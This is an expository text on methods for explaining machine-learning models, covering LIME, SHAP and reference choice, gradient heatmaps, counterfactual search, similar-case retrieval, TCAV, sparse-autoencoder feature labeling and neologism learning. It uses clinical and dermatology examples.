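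LIME can still expose a bad model quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. In another test, they deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and LIME highlighted the snow.

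Someone judging a whole model needs more than one explanation but can't read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore add a procedure that picks only as many cases as the person has time to review. It scores each input by how much it matters across all the explanations, then repeatedly adds the case that covers the most important inputs not yet covered, so the chosen explanations differ from one another.

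### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) replaces LIME's arbitrary weights with a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as the players and the model's score as the payoff.

The calculation needs the model, the case and a reference, which can be one patient or a group. With a single reference patient, let v(S) be the model's score when the inputs in the set S have this patient's values and all other inputs have the reference patient's values. If there are n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

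φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the score when input i switches to the patient's value. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i if the inputs switch one at a time in random order. A Shapley value is therefore an input's average effect over all possible orders.

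Two inputs have only two orders. Here the reference is a patient of 75 or under with normal lactate.

| Order of switching | Rise credited to age | Rise credited to lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then lactate | 0.10 (from 0.10 to 0.20) | 0.50 (from 0.20 to 0.70) |
| Lactate, then age | 0.40 (from 0.30 to 0.70) | 0.20 (from 0.10 to 0.30) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

A SHAP chart would start at the reference score of 0.10, add 0.25 for age and 0.35 for lactate, and arrive at this patient's score of 0.70. Each added value is the share of the difference between the two scores that SHAP assigns to that input.

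Normal lactate would lower the score by 0.50, from 0.70 to 0.20, but a clinician who sees "+0.35" next to lactate may think it would lower the score by 0.35. The Shapley value is smaller because it includes lactate's own 0.20 but only half of the 0.30 interaction with age. Changing age alone would lower the score by 0.40. The two separate effects add up to 0.90, but changing both inputs lowers the score by only 0.60, so no set of numbers can both give the effect of each change and add up to 0.60.

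Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that, in general, the effect of changing one input back to its reference value is only one of the many contributions averaged into a Shapley value. They also show that a Shapley value can mislead people about whether to raise or lower an input. In their example, a model with one input x gives the score 2 − (x − 1)², which is highest at x = 1. Relative to an average score of 0, a person at x = 1 gets an attribution of +2. That person might reasonably try to raise x, which would lower the score.

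The case for Shapley values is that they are the only attributions that meet three requirements. Lundberg and Lee prove this for explanations that assign each input a number and add the numbers up. The total must match the model's output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if its weights follow a particular formula. But the uniqueness proof takes v(S) as given, so it gives no basis for choosing a reference.

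Exact calculation also requires a lot of computation, because a model with 55 inputs has about 36 quadrillion possible sets S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for full enumeration at about 20 inputs. SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets, although a fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

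### The reference patient

Suppose the same patient is on a geriatric ward, and a doctor wants to know why this patient's score is higher than those of other elderly patients. The natural reference is now a patient over 75 with normal lactate, whose score is 0.20. Both patients are over 75, so age gets 0 and lactate gets the whole difference of 0.50.

| Reference | Reference risk | Age | Lactate |
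|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or under, normal lactate | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Over 75, normal lactate | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 75 or under, high lactate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A ward with equal numbers of all four types of patient | 0.325 | 0.1625 | 0.2125 |

All four rows are correct. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with a model that multiplies its two inputs. Using a different reference changes the attributions from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1. They trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices like this, and want researchers to report which choices they made. An auditor who sees "age: 0" on a chart that doesn't name the reference could easily conclude that the model ignores age.

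The last row averages the attributions over every patient on the ward. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that averaging this way, instead of inventing one average patient, is the correct way to get SHAP values for a reference group. Kumar and colleagues use Miller's idea of a foil to describe a problem with reference groups. The attributions explain why the score is 0.70 instead of the group's average of 0.325, but no patient on the ward has a score of 0.325, and a clinician may never have expected one.

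A reference group should therefore resemble the patients the expert has in mind. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) automates the choice by clustering the training data on a few selected inputs and using one cluster as the reference group. Clustering by age, for instance, would compare elderly patients with other elderly patients.

The reference group can also be too similar to the patient being explained. If every reference patient is over 75 with high lactate, both attributions are zero and the chart is empty. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) reports a version of this problem, in which references clustered tightly around the case produce non-zero values only for some strongly curved functions. It also cites Google's guidance to use a single reference only when that reference is informative. Brown and colleagues' baseline patient, built from median values,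 is a reasonable choice for a general ward but would suit a geriatric ward less well.

### Inputs that go together

Real inputs tend to be correlated, which makes it harder to define an input's absence. The calculation so far replaces an absent input with the reference patient's value and leaves the others unchanged, which statisticians call the interventional approach. What they call the conditional approach instead averages the model's score over all past patients who share the values of the inputs that are present.

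To illustrate the difference, suppose the ward's records include a third input, whether the patient lives in a nursing home, which the model does not use. Suppose also that everyone over 75 on the ward lives in a nursing home and nobody else does.

| Calculation | Age | Nursing home | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.1625 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Conditional | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.225 |

The conditional calculation credits an input that the model never uses, because knowing where a patient lives reveals the patient's age. It also cuts age's share by more than half. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect algebraically and note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different figures, depending on whether they count a sensitive input and its perfect stand-in as one input or two.

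The effect also appears in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fitted a linear model to records from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten inputs, but their conditional attributions were non-zero. If no two patients share a value for any input, as can happen with precise measurements, each value identifies the patient, and all the inputs get the same attribution whatever the model does.

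The interventional calculation has a different weakness because it runs the model on patients who could not exist. If a model uses height, weight and body-mass index, replacing only the weight produces a patient whose index doesn't match. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's output for them is weak evidence of how it behaves on real ones, but the calculation still includes that output in the average.

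*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that both approaches are meaningful in the right context. The interventional version is better for an auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses race, because the conditional version could repeat ProPublica's mistake and attribute predictions to an input that the model doesn't receive. An auditor who suspects that postcodes are a proxy for race may prefer the conditional version because it can detect that link.

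A chart labeled "SHAP" may show either version. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages, but their general-purpose method assumes that the inputs are independent, so in practice it calculates the interventional version. The method for decision trees can calculate a version of each.

### Gradient heatmaps

An image may have a million pixels, far too many for the Shapley formula, so heatmaps usually rely on gradients instead. Given an image and a label, such as "pneumonia", the software works backwards through the network to calculate how fast the label's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then colours the pixels by the size of the result. This takes a single backward pass but requires access to the model's internals. The simplest heatmap, called a saliency map, shows which pixels the score is most sensitive to at their current values.

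The two-input formula also has gradients if A and L can take values between 0 and 1. The gradient for age is 0.10 + 0.30L, which is 0.40 for this patient, and the gradient for lactate is 0.20 + 0.30A, which is 0.50. These match the effects of changing each input from 1 to 0 because the formula is a straight line in each input when the other stays fixed. A neural network's output usually follows a curve as an input changes, so its gradient may be a poor guide to the effect of anything beyond a very small change.

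A gradient can also miss an important input. Suppose the software explains the alarm, which is either on or off, instead of the risk. A tiny change to either input leaves the score well above 0.50 and the alarm on, so both gradients are zero, even though a full change to either input would turn the alarm off. Sarpong and Commey describe the same problem in networks, where a strong feature can push the score into a range where it barely changes, so the feature's gradient is close to zero.

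Integrated gradients avoid the plateau by starting from a reference image and moving gradually to the real one. The method averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the image, x′ is the reference and α runs from 0 to 1. For the elderly patient and a reference with neither sign, the gradient for age is 0.10 + 0.30α, which averages 0.25, and the average gradient for lactate is 0.35. These averages equal the Shapley values for the same reference, though the two methods can differ on other functions. The attributions add up to the difference in score, and they depend on the reference as much as Shapley values do.

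A common reference for images is an all-black picture. Any pixel that is already black matches the reference, so it gets a score of zero even if the model responded to its blackness. This could matter on a chest X-ray, where air looks dark and a collapsed lung leaves a dark area. Researchers have tried blurred images and averages over many training images instead.

Many medical heatmaps use a coarser method called Grad-CAM. An image network computes a stack of small grids, each showing how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the label's score over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids, discards negative values and stretches the result to the size of the image. This produces blurry patches, which are easier to read than scattered pixels. But if an image contains several similar objects, Grad-CAM may highlight only one.

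Even an accurate heatmap shows only a location. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the lower left lung can't tell whether the network responded to the texture of the tissue, the outline of the heart or a tube that happens to cross the area. Rudin's nearly identical heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" show the same limitation.

### Counterfactual search

Counterfactual search looks for a nearby case with a different output. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, reverse the usual training procedure. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's parameters. Their method keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input, by solving:

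min over x′, max over λ: λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the altered case, y′ is the target output, and d measures how far the altered case is from the original. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the target output. The program solves for x′, increases λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. It runs from several random starting points, which may lead to different altered cases. Each is a possible answer to the question "What is the smallest change that would have given the target output?"

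"Smallest" depends on the distance, for which Wachter and colleagues recommend:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much the input typically varies between people. Dividing a change in input k by MADₖ makes the change count for less if people often differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared differences favours changes to a few inputs over small changes to all of them.

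They showed why the choice of distance matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance-exam score and race. They searched for input changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distances, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although race is coded only as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned impossible grade averages, including 8.4 and −1.6, because grade averages span a small numerical range and even large changes to them added little to the distance. With the recommended distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the answers became readable, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score."

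The search also changed the race of both Black students in the example to white, which is direct evidence that the network's output depends on race. The white students' counterfactuals did not change race, but that doesn't show that race made no difference to their scores, because a counterfactual describes only one set of changes that reaches the target and leaves out every other influence.

In the two-input example, the target is any risk below 0.50, and the natural distance is the number of inputs that change. Two answers tie for the smallest change:

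- With normal lactate, the risk would have been 0.20 and the alarm would have stayed silent.
- If the patient had been 75 or under, the risk would have been 0.30 and the alarm would have stayed silent.

Both answers are exactly true of the model, but a doctor can treat only the lactate. A hospital could restrict the search to treatable inputs, and clinicians at the bedside would probably welcome that. But an auditor checking for age discrimination would need the answer about age, which the restriction removes.

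The search for counterfactuals works less well for images. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network label a picture as something else. The altered picture meets the definition of a counterfactual, but it tells a radiologist almost nothing. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a useful counterfactual must describe a case that is possible as well as close to the original, and that achieving this for images needed more research.

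### Explaining the alarm instead of the score

Attributing a risk score to its inputs does not account for the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) distinguish a model's prediction from the decision a system bases on it. For example, a bank may lend to someone with a high risk of default if the interest rate is high enough. The paper defines an explanation of a decision as a set of inputs that would change the decision if all of them changed, but not if only some did.

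Suppose that the ward tries three alarm thresholds. The patient's risk is 0.70 and the Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.35 throughout.

| Alarm threshold | Normal lactate only (risk 0.20) | 75 or under only (risk 0.30) | Both changes (risk 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| 0.25 | Silent | Sounds | Silent |
| 0.15 | Sounds | Sounds | Silent |

At a threshold of 0.50, changing either input is enough to stop the alarm. At 0.25, changing lactate is enough but changing age is not, even though age has a substantial attribution. At 0.15, the alarm stops only if both inputs change. A clinician who has only the attributions can't tell these situations apart.

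Calculating Shapley values for the alarm itself, with "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, only partly solves this. At a threshold of 0.25, lactate gets 1 and age gets 0, which is sensible. But each input gets ½ at both 0.50 and 0.15, although changing either input turns the alarm off at 0.50 and both must change at 0.15. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that attributions for a model's probability, its log-odds (another scale for the same probability) and its yes-or-no decision can differ in which input matters most, and even in whether an input raises or lowers the output.

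Fernández-Loría and colleagues look for inputs without which the decision would have been different. In one of their examples, a system flags a card payment made abroad at a casino. The payment might clear if the location were replaced with the cardholder's home country, or if the casino were replaced with the cardholder's usual type of purchase. Either gives a fraud analyst something specific to investigate. This approach suits alarms and flags better than routine approvals, because a system usually approves a payment when it has no evidence against it, so there may be nothing to remove.

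### Similar cases

Doctors and fraud analysts often reason from earlier cases, and software can help by retrieving archived cases similar to a new one. The program represents each case as a list of numbers, calculates the distance from the new case to each archived one, and returns the closest few with their outcomes.

For the elderly patient with high lactate, the program might return ten earlier patients who were also over 75 and had high lactate, six of whom deteriorated. That is broadly consistent with a risk of 0.70, though ten patients are too few to test the figure properly. Their records may also contain information that the model lacks. If one patient's lactate was high because of a recent seizure and soon returned to normal, the doctor can check whether the new patient has had a seizure too.

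How much the retrieved cases explain the model depends on which numbers the search compares. If it compares raw inputs, it never uses the model and would return the same ten patients for any model, even a broken one. If it compares activations from inside a neural network, it finds cases that the network represents in a similar way, which reveals something about the network but not which similarities affected the score. Rudin's interpretable bird classifier has a stronger link between cases and predictions than retrieval can add to a finished model, because it calculates its answer from comparisons with its prototypes.

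It is obvious which patients are alike when there are only two inputs, but with dozens of measurements someone has to decide whether a ten-year age difference matters more than a difference in heart rate. This is the same problem as choosing a distance for counterfactuals. Retrieval can also provide the counterfactual itself if the program looks for the most similar real patient whose score was below the threshold, instead of inventing an altered patient. The change may be larger than the smallest possible one, but it never involves an impossible value, such as a grade average of 8.4.

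The benefits for experts are uncertain. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from LIME or SHAP for professional fraud analysts and left example-based explanations for future work.

### The score and the patient

The counterfactual about lactate is true of the model but, as with low blood pressure in CHAI's sepsis example, it is not evidence that lowering lactate would help the patient. Researchers have tested that idea directly with dichloroacetate, a drug that lowers lactate in the blood. *Advances in the therapeutic applications of dichloroacetate as a metabolic regulator*, a medical review, describes a randomised trial by Stacpoole and colleagues in 252 adults with lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of lactate. Sepsis was the cause in more than half of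 them. Lactate fell by at least 20% in 66% of the 126 patients who received the drug, but their survival did not improve.

If doctors gave such a drug to the patient in the example and it brought lactate back to normal, the model's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.20 and the alarm would stop, but the patient might be as ill as before. The model learned from patients whose lactate was normal because they were less sick, not because a drug had lowered it. The trial shows that moving an input in the favourable direction can leave the outcome unchanged. It does not prove that lactate is harmless, and the review suggests that the patients may have been too ill for the change to help.

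This applies to every method here. Running the model on altered inputs shows what causes the model's output, but finding what causes the patient's outcome requires a trial or a sound causal model of the disease. Wachter and colleagues avoid causal models because such models are hard to build and unnecessary for someone who only wants to check or contest a decision. They accept that counterfactuals based on an accurate causal model might be more useful to a doctor choosing a treatment.

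### Which requirements each form meets

The table applies the six requirements for a useful explanation to the five forms, assuming that someone has carried out each calculation correctly.

| Requirement | LIME | SHAP | Gradient heatmap | Counterfactual | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True of the model | Approximately, near the case | Yes, for the stated reference; hides interactions | Yes, for very small changes; Grad-CAM is rougher | Yes, for the change it describes | Only if the search uses the model's activations |
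| In terms the expert has or can learn | Yes, if the parts are familiar | Inputs may be familiar; the numbers need teaching | Shows a place without naming a feature | Yes, if the inputs are familiar | Yes |
| Answers "why this rather than that?" | Weakly | Yes, if the reference is the expert's foil | Weakly | Yes | Only with a contrasting case |
| Expert can check it against evidence | Partly | Partly | Partly, by looking at the region | Yes, by running the model again | Yes, by reading the records |
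| Shows where the model is unreliable | No | No | No | Only if the change is absurd | Partly, if outcomes contradict the scores |
| Costs little attention | Yes, with few parts | Yes, with few inputs | Yes | Yes, with few changes | No, each record takes time to read |

In the row on evidence, "partly" means that an expert can confirm that the patient's lactate is high, or that there is a shadow where the heatmap is bright, but can't confirm from the patient's record that 0.35 is the right score for lactate.

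The biggest gap is that these explanations don't show where the model is unreliable. LIME's measure of fit describes how well the linear approximation matches the model, so the fit can be perfect even when the model is wrong about a patient. Shapley values likewise add up to the model's score whether or not that score is accurate. A hospital that wants to warn doctors about likely errors needs to supply other information with the explanation, such as the model's past accuracy on similar patients.

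Explanations that use inputs also depend on the inputs being meaningful. Doctors already know what age and lactate are, so a number attached to either is at least about something familiar. But a dermatologist checks whether a mole's border is irregular, and no single pixel or patch of pixels corresponds to that.

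## Explaining a model in human concepts

When a heatmap highlights the edge of a mole, a dermatologist still has to guess whether the network responded to the irregular border, the colour or a stray hair.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how well people make this kind of guess. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom of each, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then ran the networks on photographs without captions to see whether each network relied more on the picture or on the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps and rated how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

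### Testing for a concept

Kim and colleagues' alternative is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in which the expert chooses a concept and measures how sensitive the model is to it. It needs access to the model's activations but no retraining:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as moles with irregular borders, and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of the experiments.
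2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures.
4. Take every picture of the class in question, such as melanoma, and calculate how fast the melanoma score would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction v.
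5. Report the share of pictures for which the score would rise.

In symbols, the sensitivity for a picture x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the melanoma score. The gradient ∇h gives the effect of a small change in each activation. If X is the set of melanoma pictures, then

TCAV score = (number of pictures in X with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures in X)

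Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 5) for the irregular-border pictures and (1, 1) for the random pictures. If both groups scatter equally in all directions, v points from the random average to the irregular-border average, along (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, v is (0.6, 0.8).

| Melanoma picture | Gradient | Sensitivity S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 |
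| 2 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.1 |
| 5 | (−1, −3) | −3.0 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends on the sign of each sensitivity but not its size. The average sensitivity is only 0.06, but a dermatologist might take the 0.8 to mean that irregular borders strongly raise the melanoma score.

The vector also depends on the random pictures and on chance variation in the classifier's training, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out. If another set of random pictures turned v by about 13 degrees, to (0.40, 0.92), pictures 3 and 4 would have slightly negative sensitivities and the TCAV score would drop to 0.4. More examples make the vector more stable, but according to *α-TCAV* (2026), the scores do not necessarily stabilize too. To account for this variation, Kim and colleagues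 retrain the vector many times, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

That test removes meaningless directions, but a stable vector can still represent the wrong thing. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, presumably because the example CEOs wore suits. Similarly, if a clinic photographs suspicious moles under a brighter lamp, an "irregular border" vector may partly represent the brighter lighting. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) recommends checking that related concepts behave as expected. For example, the vectors for regular and irregular streaks should point in clearly different directions. The paper also recommends repeating the test at several layers, because different layers can represent different aspects of a concept.

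In the caption experiment, TCAV's scores closely matched what the networks relied on. The comparison with heatmaps is a little unfair, however, because Kim and colleagues checked the TCAV scores themselves and did not ask the 50 workers to interpret them.

They also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. At grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. At grade 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight at grade 1. A heatmap could have shown her where the aneurysms were in an image, but not that they influenced the network's predictions across grade 1 as a whole. This result is encouraging, though it comes from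 one doctor and one model.

### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks of. A sparse autoencoder searches for candidate concepts without being given any. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers call these directions "features", although they are internal to the model, not inputs like age or lactate.

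The method exists because single neurons are hard to name. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes this hypothesis and gives the usual training objective:

minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Here x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises using many or strong features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

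Suppose a text produces the activations (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild them from 3 units of the direction (1, 0) and 4 units of (0, 1), for a total strength of 7. Or it could use 5 units of the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, so if many texts produce activations along that direction, training tends to give it its own feature.

According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, a typical autoencoder for a language model has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and usually fewer than 1% are active at once. The features have no names, but a person can name one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If these contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the feature probably concerns mathematics, while "freind" and "adress" suggest spelling mistakes.

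Nobody can describe 200,000 features by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the standard procedure. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Some developers of the method regard these descriptions only as hypotheses.

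### Where names fail

*DECODE* distinguishes features that are badly named from features that are themselves bad. When naming a feature, a language model may miss a spelling pattern or topic that the texts share, and a better prompt might correct that. But some features respond to texts with nothing in common. Sometimes two features divide one concept arbitrarily; for example, each may respond to some mathematical terms, with no discernible rule for which ones. Each feature in such a pair looks sensible on its own, and renaming it doesn't help.

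A label can also be accurate but too general to single out one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. On average, someone who knows only a feature's label must still choose among the equivalent of about seven features.

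Part of this overlap is harmless, since the 101 features come from 18 layers and an expert could add the layer to the name. That would still leave an average of more than five features per layer with the same name. The usual score can't detect the problem, because "plural nouns" may correctly predict when each of the 101 features responds. McCann proposes a harder test, in which a judge uses the label to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that activate a similar one. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 50%.

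Controlled examples can make a name more precise. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) checked labels for directions found by independent component analysis, an older method that searches for directions along which the distribution of activations is far from a bell curve. People name these directions in much the same way as sparse-autoencoder features. Experts labelled 50 random directions in each of three language models and were highly confident about 127 of the 150 labels. For each of the 127, a second expert then wrote pairs of prompts in which one prompt should activate the direction and the other should not.

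| Original label | Label after the audit |
|---|---|
| Gaming language | video-game discourse |
| Scientific research, Citation | scientific reference-title final period |
| If-condition | then/comma after if-condition |
| Refer to a spokesperson | spokesperson/spokesman name reference |

The change from "Gaming language" to "video-game discourse" is small, though it rules out gambling. Advice about when to fight a dragon activated that direction strongly (21.5), while a similarly structured sentence about leaving before dinner barely did (0.2). The label for the citation direction changed much more. That direction activated on the full stop after a title in a reference list, reaching 16.0 for one well-known paper. An ordinary sentence about the same paper produced only 0.1. An auditor who read "Scientific research" would have expected the direction to activate on both.

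The second expert judged 121 of the labels supported and 6 partly supported, and rejected none. This result probably makes the labels look better than they are, because the audit left out the 23 labels that the first experts were less sure about, and the second expert saw each original label before testing it.

Even a precise name for a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where it has to work out which of two people receives an object. Some features responded very selectively to particular people's names, but after Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. TCAV has an advantage here because it measures an effect on the output, though only for a very small change in the activations.

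### The case for new words

All these methods describe the model in existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this is a mistake. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human counterpart, and even those that seem to match will differ on closer inspection. Familiar labels, they argue, encourage researchers to see what they hoped to find. For example, OpenAI researchers used the name "sentiment neuron" for a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a new word, as a reminder that the neuron probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

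They also think a word has about the right level of detail. A full record of a network's arithmetic is too detailed to use, and a test score is too general to explain much. A useful word leaves out most of the detail but still applies in many situations, and people can combine it with other words. As evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts, they cite four chess grandmasters who learned some from the program AlphaZero.

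One objection is that people can describe an unfamiliar concept in a sentence or a paragraph. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that the description could be very long. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but would find it tedious and could not form words such as "houseboat". Their case is weaker than their title because they defend new words as a convenience and do not show that understanding is impossible without them.

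Others take the stronger possibility seriously. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines "alien concepts" as machine concepts that no one can effectively translate into human terms. It says mechanistic interpretability rests on the conjecture that few or none of these concepts are vital to how models behave. The question remains open.

### Training a new word

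A language model represents each word at its input as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add an invented word w to the vocabulary, put it in ordinary instructions, and train only its embedding:

min over E(w): average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

E(w) is the new embedding, x is an instruction that contains w, y⁺ is a reply that shows the intended meaning, and y⁻ is a reply that does not. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to produce y⁺ relative to y⁻. Every other parameter stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever w is absent.

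They tested the method on Gemma, a Google language model. In the length experiment, they replaced "ensure" with the new word in instructions to write 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. On the test questions, none of Gemma's replies met the limits when the instructions used "ensure", but many did when they used the new word.

In the diversity experiment, Gemma learned a new word meaning "different from the previous answers" and was then asked to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within 10 tries 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Without the word, Gemma had only about a 20% chance even after 100 tries, because it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, which are two of the nine possible numbers (22%). The word made its guesses much more varied and greatly increased its chance of success.

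Both words were used to teach the model a human concept. Only one experiment went in the other direction, by training a word on the replies that Gemma itself rated highest and lowest. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to replies that were "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 to replies that were "extremely not". The latter included refusals to answer, which suggests that Gemma rates refusals poorly, but a researcher could have learned that by reading the lowest-rated replies.

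In the main follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, short replies and wrong answers. On average, each word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal replies and the training examples. They then asked Gemma about each word, had a stronger model summarise the answers as an instruction, and used that instruction in place of the word. The instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, so plain English captured most of the effect. Single-word synonyms did much worse, closing 39% even when the best one was chosen for each concept.

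Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the request also shortened replies from Gemini, a different model. No English speaker would predict this effect from the word "lack", and the researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions. The two were almost equal for short answers, where the word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%, but the instruction did better for answers suited to children, at 85.7% against 69.2%. Later projects mostly use new words to control models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) trains them as skills that a model can combine. In *Neologism Inoculation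 Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) attach an unwanted behaviour to a new word during training and then remove the word.

### When a new word helps an expert

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly suggests that new terms are useful where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved. Short answers and child-friendly answers don't need new terms by this test, since English already has words for both.

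Hewitt and colleagues provide a better candidate in their follow-up. They trained a new word for replies to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference reply, a concept for which there is no everyday word. Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time when prompted with the new word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. This shows that the concept is hard to convey with a few examples. English may still be able to express it, since they did not compare the word with a careful English description.

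The citation label needed to be more precise, but existing words were enough. "The full stop after a title in a reference list" is clumsy, but any auditor can immediately understand and test it. The experts who wrote "plural nouns" 101 times had also added notes to some of the features, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages". Keeping those notes would have distinguished some of the features without new vocabulary.

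Suppose a skin classifier relies on a particular combination of border, colour and texture that dermatologists have never named. A short name would save them from repeating a paragraph-long description if the combination mattered in many cases, but the description would be enough if it turned up once a year. Calling the combination "irregular border" would be worse than giving it no name, because dermatologists would apply their own criteria and misjudge when the model would raise its score. They might also trust the model more than they should, as the doctors in Han and colleagues' study did when a heatmap matched their medical knowledge.

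A familiar label is safest when someone has tested it on cases where it might not match the model's behavior, such as a smooth-edged mole that activates the "irregular border" direction, or an irregular one that does not. If mismatches are rare and don't affect decisions, the familiar label is good enough. If they follow a pattern, the expert needs a narrower phrase, or a new word if no reasonable phrase fits.

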